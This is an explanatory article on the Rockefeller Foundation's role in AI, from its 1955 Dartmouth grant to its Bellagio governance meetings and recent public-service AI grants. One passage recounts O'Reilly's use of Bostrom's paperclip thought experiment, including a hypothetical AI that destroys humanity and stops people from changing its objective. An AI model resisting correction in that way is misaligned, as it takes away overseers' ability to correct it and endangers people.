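# The Rockefeller Foundation's funding and convenings on AI governance

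## The Rockefeller Foundation and its early funding of computing and AI

The Rockefeller Foundation is a private American philanthropy based in New York. The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller endowed it, and the New York legislature created it by special act in 1913 "to promote the well-being of mankind throughout the world". According to the foundation's *Annual Report, 1955* (1955), that charter left the trustees wide freedom of action. The foundation is best known for its work in public health and agriculture, and artificial intelligence has been a small part of its giving. In 1955 it agreed to pay for part of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College that many histories treat as the beginning of the field, and in 2019 it returned to the subject with meetings on how to govern AI.

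AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and practices that guide how people build and use AI and that respond to its effects. The foundation has since put more of its effort into AI for public good, which means using AI to improve health, farming, energy, jobs or public services. AI safety, the main concern of a separate group of funders, is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including harm their makers did not intend.

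### Size, methods and records

The foundation held about $6.4 billion in assets in 2024, according to Grantable's *The Rockefeller Foundation* (2026), a profile that the grants-software company generated by machine from the foundation's Form 990-PF. Private foundations list every grant they paid on this yearly US tax return. The profile also lists $233.2 million in grants for 2024 and $395.9 million in "qualifying distributions", a broader tax measure that also includes charitable running costs and programme-related investments (loans or equity stakes made for a charitable purpose). The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) reported awards of more than $350 million to 204 partners for 2025, but that total combines grants and investments, so it does not show that grant-making grew.

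Besides making grants, the foundation forms partnerships with governments, companies and other charities, and supports convenings, which are meetings that it organises, hosts or pays for so that invited people can work on a problem together. Many convenings take place at the Bellagio Center, its conference and residency centre on Lake Como in Italy, which hosted 62 of them in 2024, according to Grantable. The foundation does not accept unsolicited proposals. *Our Grants*, its web page on grants, has a searchable database that goes back only about five years and refers readers to the 990-PF returns for the complete list, so anyone tracing a grant from 2019 has to use the returns. Grants from the 1950s can be traced through the printed annual reports and the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the foundation's papers.

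Two other organisations share the Rockefeller name. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which John D. Rockefeller's grandchildren ran in the 1950s, had its own officers, trustees and money, though three of its trustees also sat on the foundation's board. The fund's *1954-1955 Report* (1956) lists contributions of $1.76 million for 1955. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which manages giving for other donors, is relevant here only because it manages the Humanity AI fund.

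### Warren Weaver and machine translation

The foundation's interest in computing owed most to Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed its natural sciences division from 1932 to 1955, according to the National Library of Medicine. In the 1930s the foundation funded a calculating machine that the engineer Vannevar Bush was building at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Rockefeller Differential Analyzer, dedicated in 1942, weighed 100 tons and contained 2,000 vacuum tubes and 150 motors, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. It was an analog computer, which solves a problem by using a physical process that behaves the same way, and it was one of the last large mechanical machines of its type. In the 1940s another grant supported a study of feedback loops in the human body by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his collaborator Arturo Rosenblueth. Wiener's book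 *Cybernetics* (1948), on control and communication in animals and machines, grew partly out of that work. Weaver also wrote a book on information theory with Claude Shannon, the field's founder, who later signed the Dartmouth application.

Weaver's own contribution to computing was to propose using computers for translation. John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, traced the first corroborated mention of translation by computer to early March 1947, when Weaver wrote to Wiener about it and discussed it with the British computer pioneer Andrew Booth. Weaver (1947) wrote that when he looked at an article in Russian, he told himself that it was "really written in English" but had "been coded in some strange symbols", and that he would now decode it. In his reply, reproduced in History of Information's *Warren Weaver Suggests Applying Cryptanalysis Techniques to Translation*, Wiener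 opened with thanks for the foundation's many favours but was not optimistic about the scheme.

Weaver persisted, and in July 1949 he circulated a memorandum entitled "Translation". In a covering note, Weaver (1949) admitted that he had worried about the "probable naivete" of his ideas and hoped only to stimulate someone with the knowledge to do something about them. He began his argument with a wartime story about a mathematician he called P, a former German who had learned Turkish in Istanbul. P enciphered a message in Turkish for a colleague who wanted to test a deciphering technique, and the colleague recovered the text without knowing what language it was in. Weaver took this as a sign that languages share something that a codebreaker can use. Scientific American's *Translating Machines?* (1949) summarised his point that the frequencies of certain letter combinations, the average intervals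 between letters and other such patterns are to some degree the same in all languages. A fast computer might then decipher a foreign text into English as if it were written in code.

The analogy is incomplete because P's colleague recovered a Turkish text, which someone who knew Turkish still had to read. A simple cipher replaces each sign with another and leaves the underlying sentence intact, but words in two languages do not correspond one to one. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who held the first full-time post in machine translation, at MIT, estimated that if a machine offered every possible equivalent for each word of a ten-word sentence, it could easily produce several thousand more or less meaningful combinations.

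The memorandum did, though, stimulate work in the field, as Weaver had hoped. Among those who took it up were Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington, and Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, judged the memorandum probably the most influential publication of the field's early days. He put the number of recipients at about 30, while a survey by See (1964) gives some 200. The foundation followed up in November 1950, when one of its staff, W. F. Loomis, wrote to people in the field to ask what they were doing. Loomis (1951) reported the answers to Weaver in *Mechanical Translation*.

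Bar-Hillel, who had worked under a Rockefeller grant, then organised the first conference on machine translation, at MIT from 17 to 20 June 1952. Participants received Weaver's memorandum and Loomis's survey beforehand, according to the documents listed in *Conference on Mechanical Translation*. Hutchins (1997), in *Looking back to 1952*, named 18 participants, including people from IBM and the Department of Defense. Nobody had yet programmed a computer to translate anything, and much of the discussion was about how much a human editor would have to prepare the text before the machine translated it, or correct it afterwards.

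Public funding followed in 1954, when researchers at Georgetown University and IBM showed that a computer could carry out prescribed linguistic operations and the National Science Foundation made the first federal grant for a machine translation project, to MIT. The Rockefeller Foundation's annual report for 1955 lists a further $3,000 to MIT for a journal on machine translation.

### The Dartmouth grant

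The Dartmouth workshop began when John McCarthy, a mathematician, made an unsolicited approach to the foundation in February 1955, the month he arrived at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The foundation's present rule on unsolicited proposals would exclude such an approach. In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, Grace Solomonoff reconstructed the events that followed, using the foundation's file and participants' notes, chiefly those of her husband Ray. In June, McCarthy and Shannon visited Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, to discuss what kind of proposal it might fund. Morison was very unsure that the foundation would pay for anything so visionary.

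McCarthy pressed on, with three co-applicants: Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; and Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM. On 31 August McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for support for a "2 month, 10 man study". It would rest on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They listed seven topics:

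- how to program computers for such tasks;
- how to make them use language;
- networks of artificial neurons;
- how to measure the efficiency of a calculation;
- machines that improve themselves;
- the forming of abstractions;
- the part that randomness plays in creative thought.

"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" lists seven topics and predicts a significant advance on at least one of them in a single summer. None of the topics concerns the effects of intelligent machines on society or how to control them. The proposal presents self-improvement, which now worries many people who work on AI safety, as a promising research problem.

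The applicants wanted $13,500. (McCarthy later gave the figure as $15,000, writing from memory without consulting documents.) Weaver was reserved about the idea and left the decision to Morison. On 30 November Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. In his letter, which the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes, he said that "mathematical models for thought" were still difficult to grasp clearly. He thought they merited "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach", but said his colleagues hesitated to risk a substantial sum.

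Morison, who decided on the computing grant, was a medical research director, but a study of machines that form concepts was fairly close to his division's interests. The division had a programme on the biological basis of behaviour, and according to the Rockefeller Foundation's annual report for that year, neurophysiologists were finding it useful to learn how computers function.

By its own standards, the Rockefeller Foundation risked very little money on the Dartmouth workshop. The foundation's *Second Quarterly Report, 1954* (1954) announced grants of $6,263,622 for three months, and the workshop award was about 0.1 per cent of that. In 1955 the foundation also gave Dartmouth $50,000 for research on living cells. Three years later, according to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *$1,500,000 Grant* (1958), it gave the college $1.5 million, 200 times the workshop's budget, to develop a programme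 in the medical sciences.

The workshop ran longer than the five weeks in Morison's offer. According to Ray Solomonoff's notes, it lasted about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August 1956. Only Solomonoff, McCarthy and Minsky stayed throughout. Two of the eleven people on the list McCarthy sent Morison in May never came, and the daily sessions drew between three and eight people. IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND helped their own researchers attend, so the foundation did not cover the whole cost.

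In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) reported that there had been "no real joint work". People already working on AI mostly continued with their earlier approaches, and those who mainly worked on something else did not take it up. He doubted that the organisers had spent the $7,500, because the money came through in December, when most people had firm plans for the summer. In hindsight, he thought they should have aimed for 1957.

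Only two groups arrived with results from working programs. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with Cliff Shaw to prove theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers. McCarthy traced two later achievements to the summer. Minsky's suggestion about geometry led to a theorem-proving program at IBM by 1959, and an idea McCarthy took from Newell, Simon and Shaw went into Lisp, the programming language he began in 1958 and AI researchers used for decades.

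### The claim to have helped launch AI

In a November 2025 press release, the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) stated that the term "artificial intelligence" "was coined in a 1956 five-week Dartmouth conference" which it had funded. The date is wrong, because the term appears in the title of the August 1955 application, more than nine months before the workshop opened and three months before Morison offered any money. The Foundation's article from the same month, *Seventy Years After the Birth of AI, the Work Begins*, gives the correct date, while Dartmouth makes the same mistake in its own anniversary text. The Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences* describes the application as apparently the first appearance of the phrase. The caution is justified because McCarthy vaguely remembered coming across the phrase before, though nobody has found where.

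The slip is small, but it affects what the foundation can take credit for. McCarthy had already chosen the name when he applied for the workshop's funding, because he wanted, as he put it, to nail the flag to the mast. The foundation therefore can't say that it paid for the naming of the field.

Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, makes a much larger claim, that the grant "initiated a vast and valuable new area of knowledge". The history of computing gives this little support. In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh argued that AI began as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win research support. It took in existing lines of work, such as automata theory and neural networks. Simon and Newell had worked out the Logic Theorist on paper about six months before they came to Dartmouth.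 McCarthy himself dated the first continuous work on AI to 1954 and credited it to Simon and Newell.

If Morison had said no, most of this research would probably still have gone ahead. Samuel had his job at IBM, and the Logic Theorist was well under way. The four applicants already knew one another, and McCarthy had discussed the Logic Theorist with Newell and Simon before the summer, so even the exchange that led to Lisp could have happened elsewhere. Another sponsor might also have come forward. The Macy Foundation, another American philanthropy, had paid for a series of cybernetics conferences between 1946 and 1953.

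The workshop probably helped the name "artificial intelligence" catch on. Shannon had kept any hint of machine intelligence out of the title of a collection of papers he and McCarthy were editing, and Newell and Simon went on calling their subject "complex information processing" for some years. The Dartmouth workshop used the bolder name, and its participants included McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, who between them founded the three leading American centres of AI research, at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon. McCarthy thought the workshop had been important to the field's future, and recalled that when he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958, they met enthusiasm rather than a blank stare.

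The foundation helped to launch AI, but it would be an exaggeration to say that its money started the field. Without the grant, the field would probably have grown at much the same pace, though perhaps under another name and with its founders slower to see themselves as a group.

The foundation's records of support for MIT's Computation Center run to 1963, but the Rockefeller Archive Center calls Dartmouth the high-water mark of the foundation's funding for computer science. As military and corporate research increasingly drove the industry, the foundation's money became less necessary. It did not take up AI again for more than half a century.

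## AI governance at Bellagio and the projects that followed

The foundation returned to AI in October 2019, when it invited people to the Bellagio Center to discuss how society should steer a technology already in wide use. It then published a collection of their essays, organised a symposium with two universities and made a few grants. The foundation explained its reasoning for this work most clearly in a web page it wrote after the symposium.

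### The argument for a new field

The Rockefeller Foundation's *Bold action and novel approaches* defines AI governance as the "practices, pacts, processes and laws" that monitor both intended and unintended uses of AI and respond to the consequences. This broad definition covers company audits and industry agreements as well as statutes, so it leaves room for private bodies to do much of the governing.

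The foundation argued that a new technology does best at first without rules, because inventors are free to experiment. Its risks multiply with its uses, however, and at some point public concern outweighs the benefit of leaving inventors alone. The foundation argued that rules introduced at that point can speed up progress. As examples, it said that worries about car safety fell after speed limits and traffic lights became law, and that drug approval expanded work on cures because manufacturers knew that independent agencies were responsible for checking that medicines were safe and effective.

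The foundation also held that principles alone change little. According to *SRI and the Rockefeller Foundation partner on building tangible solutions* (Jankovic, 2021), the OECD, UNESCO, Google and Microsoft had all drafted ethical principles for AI, but very few practical solutions had followed. A principle such as fairness doesn't specify what a developer should measure or give anyone the power to intervene. In a letter to the symposium's participants, Zia Khan, the foundation's senior vice president for innovation, wrote that there was "no one-time fix", since nobody could anticipate tomorrow's problems. He concluded that AI governance needed a new field, with its own ideas, community, practices and institutions.

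Drug approval supports the argument better than the other historical example, cars. The car example is about public confidence, and a technology can become more acceptable without developing any faster. A drug approval agency examines each product for a stated use before anyone may sell it, so buyers can trust what they could not check themselves. The foundation gave no figures for the effect on research. Approval also takes time and money, so it helps innovation only if the added trust outweighs the delay.

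AI is a poor fit for that model in general. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *AI+1* (2020), the collection of essays from the Bellagio meeting, Nils Gilman and Maya Indira Ganesh examined the call for "an FDA for AI", modelled on the US agency that approves medicines. They objected that AI is a general-purpose technology built into many industries and products, rather than a distinct industry or a specific set of products. Writers from the foundation later accepted much of this in Asia Times, saying that the term "good AI" is as meaningless as "good electricity". Also in *AI+1*, the data scientist Hilary Mason said that if reviewing each model cost around a million dollars, only companies with global scale could afford it, and start-ups could not compete.

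The analogy works best for a narrow product, such as software that reads medical scans, because a regulator can define what it means for the product to work. The foundation likewise recommended building governance around specific uses, noting that automated cars raise quite different issues from bail decisions.

### The month at Bellagio

The foundation designed "A Month of AI in Bellagio" itself, after months of consulting experts. In *We're Designing a Responsible AI Future*, Hunter Goldman, a director of innovation at the foundation, wrote that the programme combined a month of residencies, during which people stay at the centre to work on their own projects, with three week-long conferences. He wrote that the overall aim was a collective vision of how AI could promote social goals and people's well-being. He also wanted participants to start projects together, and expected the first results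 no sooner than 30 days after the opening conference.

That conference covered algorithmic bias, the institutions needed to govern AI, and what it means to be a human with agency. The following July, the Rockefeller Foundation published a group photograph with a caption naming 45 people, including its own staff. They included the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, the economist Mariana Mazzucato, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, the Brazilian lawyer Ronaldo Lemos, and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher on bias in facial recognition.

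Khan later reported that the meeting had produced "a strong consensus on the need for AI governance". The foundation had put governing institutions on the agenda beforehand, but the participants may well have helped to make the subject a priority. By July 2020 the foundation was calling for a new rule-making system inspired by Bretton Woods, the 1944 agreements that created the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. It said it had settled on governance while debating the essays and combining them with "many other partnerships and conversations", so the meeting was one influence among several.

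### What AI+1 proposed

*AI+1* is the clearest product of the 2019 meeting. Fourteen participants contributed to it, and Khan introduces it as a notebook of ideas that is neither comprehensive nor prescriptive. Several of the essays still make specific proposals, and their most common concern is the power of large technology companies.

O'Reilly's opening essay separates two levels of governance. At the lower level, engineers constantly update their algorithms in response to new information, which technology companies do fairly well. At the higher level, people choose the outcome that the algorithms pursue, which the companies struggle to do. Facebook, for example, set its systems to maximise engagement in the belief that this would bring friends closer, but the result was divisiveness and addictive behaviour. O'Reilly therefore wanted regulators to govern by outcomes and to change rules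 whenever they fail to produce those outcomes.

O'Reilly also borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine with the single goal of making paper clips destroys humanity because people are in the way. This is the closest that *AI+1* comes to discussing AI safety. O'Reilly warned that a self-aware AI with one fixed objective might stop people from changing it, but he used the story mainly to criticise companies that maximise shareholder value regardless of the harm to people.

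In her essay on access to information, Schaake argued that lawmakers and regulators cannot judge systems that companies hide behind trade secrets. She therefore proposed scrutiny that increases with a system's risks and effects on people's rights. A system that uses children's data in schools would need specific oversight, while one that checks the colour of paint would need much less. She also wanted governments to write accountability into their contracts when they buy technology.

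The most detailed scheme came from the artist and technologist Amir Baradaran and two lawyers, Katarzyna Szymielewicz and Richard Whitt. They proposed separating the storage of personal data from its analysis. Regulation or market pressure would make platforms offer a standard interface through which people could see their data, correct it and move it elsewhere. Other developers could then build their own services on the same data, such as a newsfeed that stops at 10 p.m. Each person could appoint a "digital fiduciary", an agent with legal duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, and later a personal AI that would negotiate with websites for them. The three admitted that the scheme was not yet mature enough even for a prototype.

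Three chapters deal with data for public purposes. Stefaan Verhulst proposed that companies appoint "chief data stewards" to share private data safely with public bodies and researchers. Tim Davies warned that the design of a database can exclude people before any algorithm runs, for instance through a form that offers only two genders. Claudia Juech described a tablet tool for diagnosing young children in Burkina Faso. By January 2020, about 1,150 clinics, or 70 per cent of the country's total, were using it. She credited its success more to long relationships with officials and health workers' part in the design than to the technology.

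The other contributions are more reflective. Andrew Zolli expected AI to help and harm people in almost every area of life, and asked what would happen if societies directed it towards well-being instead of efficient production. In a conversation, Mason and Jake Porway argued that a company must be a responsible business to build responsible AI, and doubted that engineers should make the ethical decisions alone. Besides her essay with Gilman on metaphors, Ganesh wrote about supposedly driverless cars that still need an attentive human and use cameras and sensors to monitor that person. Sarah Newman contributed an artwork made of questions, such as whether readers would trust a robot trained on their own behaviour. In the conclusion, Goldman promised another meeting to start mapping a new system of AI governance.

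Press and online coverage of the report was friendly but barely examined its proposals. *AI+1 explores how we might not only govern emerging technology*, in the design magazine It's Nice That, called the report a "fascinating exploration" and devoted much of its space to the illustrations and layout. The Living Library's *AI+1* reproduced the foundation's own summary, and the site's chief curator, Verhulst, was one of the report's essayists.

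The most pointed criticism was of the first conference, held from 9 to 12 October, and came from a participant, Payal Arora, who studies how people in the global South use technology. In *Rockefeller Foundation Workshop on Responsible AI Futures*, Arora (2019) wrote that the participants came from different disciplines but mainly from "the Anglo-Saxon region". She thought that US concerns had dominated, with much talk of decentralising technology and of the harms of facial recognition and financial technology. She argued that where resources are scarce, people may see more benefit in large integrated platforms and in close ties between business and government, and users tend to be enthusiastic about technology.

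*AI+1* partly supports her criticism. O'Reilly wanted to distribute the power of AI, and the scheme for personal data would take control away from the platforms. But Juech's chapter is about West Africa, and Porway discussed foreign innovators who collected Kenyans' data without returning it to them. Khan admitted in his introduction that the organisers "didn't have every voice we needed in the room", though he did not say who was missing or mention Arora. Neither Arora nor Lemos was among the fourteen contributors.

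The foundation chose partners in California and Toronto for its next meeting. A clearer change came in August 2023, when it devoted its Bellagio newsletter to AI and included an interview with Lemos on how to protect the global South from AI's worst effects.

### The 2020 symposium and regulatory markets

The meeting that Goldman had promised took place online on 4 December 2020. The foundation initiated it and partnered with Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS) and the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Innovating AI Governance* (2020), CASBS led a session on unanswered research questions, and the Toronto institute led another on turning principles into practice. A two-day workshop was to follow in February 2021. The organisers aimed to prepare three to five projects,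 each with a work plan, staff and a method of evaluation, to try out governance frameworks for global use.

The foundation's account of the symposium lists many possible measures, including regular audits of algorithms, certificates like those for fair-trade goods, and a rule that government agencies buy only AI that has passed a safety check. It also lists a body like Underwriters Laboratories, the American non-profit that developed safety testing for electrical products.

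The preparatory reading also covered regulatory markets, an idea that Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who directed the Toronto institute, had helped to develop. In a regulatory market, a government decides what outcome it wants and leaves private regulators to work out how to achieve it. Suppose the product is software that interviews job applicants:

1. The government sets a target, such as a limit on how far error rates may differ between groups of applicants.
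2. It licenses several private regulators, after each has shown that its methods can meet the target.
3. Every company that sells the software must hire one of these regulators, which can test the product and demand changes.
4. The regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or better methods, while the government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

The scheme could draw on technical skill that governments lack, and competition might reduce the costs that worried Mason. Its obvious weakness is that companies choose and pay their own regulators, so they have a reason to prefer lenient ones. The scheme therefore depends on the government's ability to measure the outcome for itself. Porway had used almost the same case in *AI+1*, where he said it is really hard to test rigorously whether an AI interviewer is more biased than a human one. O'Reilly's Facebook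 example suggests that competing regulators could also become very good at meeting a badly chosen target.

The foundation had already moved towards this idea in July 2020, when it proposed combining "government's moral authority to set social goals" with the private sector's ability to invent new forms of regulation. After the symposium, it suggested that governance could be assigned to outside specialists, and that an independent body could write its tests in code and run models through them. It did not commit to a full regulatory market.

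The February date seems to have been postponed. In late March 2021, Jankovic still described adapting the workshop for an online venue as the initiative's next step, with a session due in the spring. Neither the foundation's account of the symposium nor the Rockefeller Foundation's 2023 retrospective on its AI meetings names any of the three to five projects.

### The grants

The foundation made three related grants to universities in 2021, one in April and two in December, and announced two to research and advocacy groups in March 2022. Its grants database lists the university grants, and its *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) describes the other two.

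| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2021 | Stanford, CASBS | $199,764 | A field of AI practice that combines data science with social and behavioural science |
| 8 December 2021 | Toronto, Schwartz Reisman Institute | $350,000 | Work on how to construct systems for AI governance |
| 8 December 2021 | Stanford, Institute for Human-Centered AI | $109,659 | A competition to create third-party systems for auditing AI |
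| Announced 28 March 2022 | Black in AI | $300,000 | A network of Black scholars and engineers |
| Announced 28 March 2022 | Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | Nearly $200,000 | Research on AI's harms to marginalised groups |

The five grants total about $1.16 million. On the day of the December awards, the foundation also gave University College London $1 million for a policy lab in South Africa. The table omits another grant the foundation made to the Toronto institute for research papers, project briefs and a virtual convening on AI governance.

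CASBS and the Toronto institute had run the symposium, so their grants clearly continued its work. The audit competition can also be traced to earlier events. Schaake, a fellow of the Stanford institute that received the money, had called for outside scrutiny of algorithms. In July 2020 the foundation had mentioned plans for an "algorithmic vulnerability bounty", which would presumably reward people for finding flaws in algorithms, and audits came up again at the symposium. The link to Bellagio is weaker for Black in AI and DAIR. Bias was a topic of the 2019 conference, but the foundation did not mention that meeting when it announced the two grants.

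The database lists the purpose of each grant but not its results, so it is harder to say what the money achieved. Black in AI had 5,000 members in more than 50 countries when the Rockefeller Foundation announced its grant, and the MacArthur Foundation later reported over 6,000 members in more than 100 countries. MacArthur also gave the group $300,000 in both 2023 and 2025, so Rockefeller's grant was not the only funding behind the growth.

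The computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched DAIR in December 2021. Code for Science & Society's *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S* announced that the charity would be DAIR's organisational home, which is why the Rockefeller Foundation's database lists the grant under the charity's name. The Ford Foundation had already approved $1 million for DAIR that October, about five times Rockefeller's contribution, and the institute would almost certainly have opened without Rockefeller's grant. MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records a further $800,000 in 2025 and describes work that includes collecting data marginalised groups can use to argue for change.

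### Bellagio since 2022

The foundation continued to bring people to Bellagio to work on AI governance. Hadfield held a residency there in 2022 for a project called "Reinventing global governance for AI", according to the foundation. In the retrospective a year later, she proposed national registries for AI, so that a government could act if it discovered bad behaviour and wanted a safety investigation. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and another participant in the 2019 meeting, called for developers to test models for their effects on people's lives before releasing them. The foundation wrote in the same piece that it had been "ahead of the curve" in 2019. That is a fair description of the timing, since the meeting took place three years before ChatGPT, but it is not evidence of the meeting's influence.

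The residencies' themes have since moved from governing AI towards using it for public good. For 2023, the Rockefeller Foundation's *Governance and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Residency* sought people who could help prevent AI from worsening inequality and bias. For 2026, the foundation asked for ways to use AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets on poverty, health and similar problems. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) named AI and technology as one of seven areas of work for that year's 87 residents, and listed "Artificial Intelligence for Good" among its interests for 2027. These themes do not exclude work on governance. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab reports that Nathan C. Walker will be a resident in March 2027 in recognition of his research on AI and human rights.

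The centre also hosts meetings that other organisations design. From 27 April to 1 May 2026 the AI Disclosures Project, a research group that O'Reilly directs with the economist Ilan Strauss, brought 20 experts there to discuss how AI markets could reward the people whose work the systems use. The group's *Missing Mechanisms for the Future Human+AI Economy* (2026) names it as the convener, and O'Reilly and Strauss led much of the programme. Participants examined Microsoft's marketplace for licensing publishers' content to AI services, a proposal for a neutral public index of the web, and ways for an AI agent to credit and pay for the material it reads, then split into working groups. The project completed a report for its donors on 20 May and said that prototypes and technical proposals would follow.

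O'Reilly (2026) described the meeting as "Rockefeller-sponsored" in *The Architecture of Participation*. The foundation therefore deserves credit for making it possible, but the agenda and any resulting proposals belong to the project. There is some continuity with 2019. O'Reilly's essay in *AI+1* complained that Google had stopped sending many of its users to the websites that supplied its answers, and participants in the 2026 meeting looked for remedies to a similar problem in AI. He and Mazzucato, who both attended in 2019, later worked with Strauss on research into how platforms profit from users' attention. Meeting at Bellagio may have contributed to that collaboration, but people with such similar interests could easily have met elsewhere.

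## Grants and partnerships for AI in public services and development

The Bellagio meetings were mostly about the terms on which people should use AI, but the foundation has put far more money into AI for public good. A city uses AI for public good when it sends flood warnings through a chatbot, and it governs AI when it decides who checks the warnings, what data the chatbot may keep and who is responsible for mistakes. One project can involve both, but a funder can also pay for the chatbot and let others set the rules.

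Rajiv Shah, who ran the US government's aid agency before he became the Rockefeller Foundation's president in 2017, has argued for this work mainly on grounds of public trust. When the foundation announced a programme for US states in November 2025, he said that AI could make government "faster, fairer, and more responsive", but only if its builders put public trust at the centre. He expected shared infrastructure and real-world trials to strengthen people's confidence in public services. In October 2026, he said in the foundation's *Rockefeller Foundation, OpenAI Foundation Announce $50 Million Partnership* that three years of projects in Cali, Cape Town, Rio de Janeiro and elsewhere had shown what city leaders, researchers and local innovators could do together, and that more cities should have the same chance. His argument depends on the results of those projects, which are still limited.

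One lesson the Rockefeller Foundation drew in its impact report for 2025 was to "broker new connections, not new AI technology". According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Development*, the foundation's staff bring together philanthropies, technology companies and the people who do the work locally. This is why so many of the programmes have a partner with ties to an AI company.

### The $18 million figure

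In November 2025 the foundation said its investments in AI totaled more than $18 million. It gave four examples, all of which use AI: BlueConduit, which started in Flint, Michigan, and helps American cities find lead water pipes; Atlas AI, which works on economic development and infrastructure in sub-Saharan Africa; Digital Green, which helps farmers in Africa and South Asia produce more; and a system in Cali that forecasts dengue outbreaks. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive described the whole sum as money for AI in the public sector, which is too narrow because the examples include help for farmers. The foundation did not say which years the total covers or whether it includes the governance grants of 2021 and 2022.

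AI was a small part of the foundation's work until late 2025. The $18 million is a cumulative total, while the foundation usually reports its giving by year. If it had spent the full $18 million in 2025, AI would have received about 5 per cent of that year's awards of more than $350 million. Spread evenly over the six years after the first Bellagio meeting on AI, the total is $3 million a year, or less than 1 per cent of the 2025 level.

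### data.org

The total probably leaves out much of what the foundation gave to data.org. In January 2019, the foundation and Mastercard's philanthropic arm, the Center for Inclusive Growth, pledged $50 million over five years to help charities and public bodies use data science. A year later they launched data.org to build up the field. If they split the pledge equally, the foundation's share would have come to $25 million, more than its stated total for AI. Data science overlaps with AI, but it also includes ordinary statistics and organizing records.

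data.org runs competitions and training. In 2020 it offered $10 million through its Inclusive Growth and Recovery Challenge, which drew more than 1,200 applications from 110 countries. It chose eight winners, or about one applicant in 150. One of them, the Basel Agency for Sustainable Energy, worked on an app that tells small farmers how long their produce will keep in a shared cold store. For training, data.org works with universities through its Capacity Accelerator Network and aims to produce one million data practitioners for social causes by 2032. The reasoning is sound, since a charity with nobody who can handle data will get little from a grant for software. But a count of people trained would not show whether the organisations that hired them served anyone better.

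### The AI Readiness Project

The AI Readiness Project involves both using AI and governing it. The foundation launched it in November 2025 with the Center for Civic Futures, an American non-profit that helps governments adopt new technology. The center had spent the previous year bringing together AI advisers and technology leaders from more than 30 states, and the foundation aimed to fund the network's expansion to all 50 states, the US territories and tribal nations by the end of 2026.

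State employees were using AI before most states had settled how they should use it. Smart Cities Dive cited a survey in which 82 per cent of state chief information officers reported that their employees used AI in daily work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. In another survey, half of residents said they were uncomfortable with government agencies using AI for public services, up from 45 per cent.

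The project launched with three working groups. One drafts guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Another studies how AI is changing public employees' jobs, and the third develops shared methods for checking AI systems for poor performance and bias. The groups meet monthly and are supposed to produce materials officials can use directly, such as a template for buying AI. An online Government AI Knowledge Hub would then make the templates, policies and case studies available to everyone.

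The partners also promised at least ten state pilots in 2026, with examples including updating the old software that many agencies still depend on and monitoring AI systems already in service. Updating old software with AI is a use of the technology, while monitoring is closer to governance. A purchasing template is a practical form of governance, because a state that writes audit rights into its contracts can enforce them. Schaake had recommended much the same in *AI+1*. Of the foundation's recent programmes, this one continues the Bellagio work most directly.

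The 50 states, the ten pilots and the hub were targets for 2026, so they don't show what the project delivered. At the launch, the partners already had the network of 30 states and the three working groups. The pilots will be the better test of the project, particularly if the center also publishes the ones that go badly.

### The 2023 meeting and three city projects

In 2023 the foundation and OpenAI organised a convening on how cities could use AI. More than 40 civic leaders from six continents attended, along with academics, philanthropists and non-profit groups. They said that cities lacked the talent, tools and money to apply AI responsibly. The foundation then supported one project each in Rio de Janeiro, Cali and Cape Town.

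The project in Rio is the best documented. The Rockefeller Foundation's grants database lists $200,000 to Columbia University for the 18 months from 30 November 2024, for work in two poor neighbourhoods that often flood. The university's centre in Rio built a chatbot on WhatsApp, which nearly every Brazilian with a smartphone uses. The chatbot warns residents of floods and landslides, and they can reply with their own reports. AI sorts the reports, and a human operator at the city decides how urgent each one is.

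Abbud, in *How AI Is Helping Rio de Janeiro Respond to Climate Disasters*, an article for the foundation, described a test during a storm in February, when the project sent messages to 2,000 residents. At most 65 per cent of the messages were read, and 70 per cent of those were opened within two hours. At most about 46 per cent of all the messages were therefore read in that time, which is respectable for text messages but leaves many people unwarned. In May the chatbot passed on a report about a 65-year-old woman with floodwater in her yard, and officials responded at once. Flood warnings are meant to prevent injuries and property losses, but Abbud gave no figures for how many were avoided.

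Rio also had advantages that other cities may lack. Its technology agency has more than 600 employees and spent 2020 to 2025 combining the records of separate departments. The foundation's $200,000 paid for a useful addition to a much larger public investment. Because the city owns the platform, it can keep the chatbot running after the grant ends.

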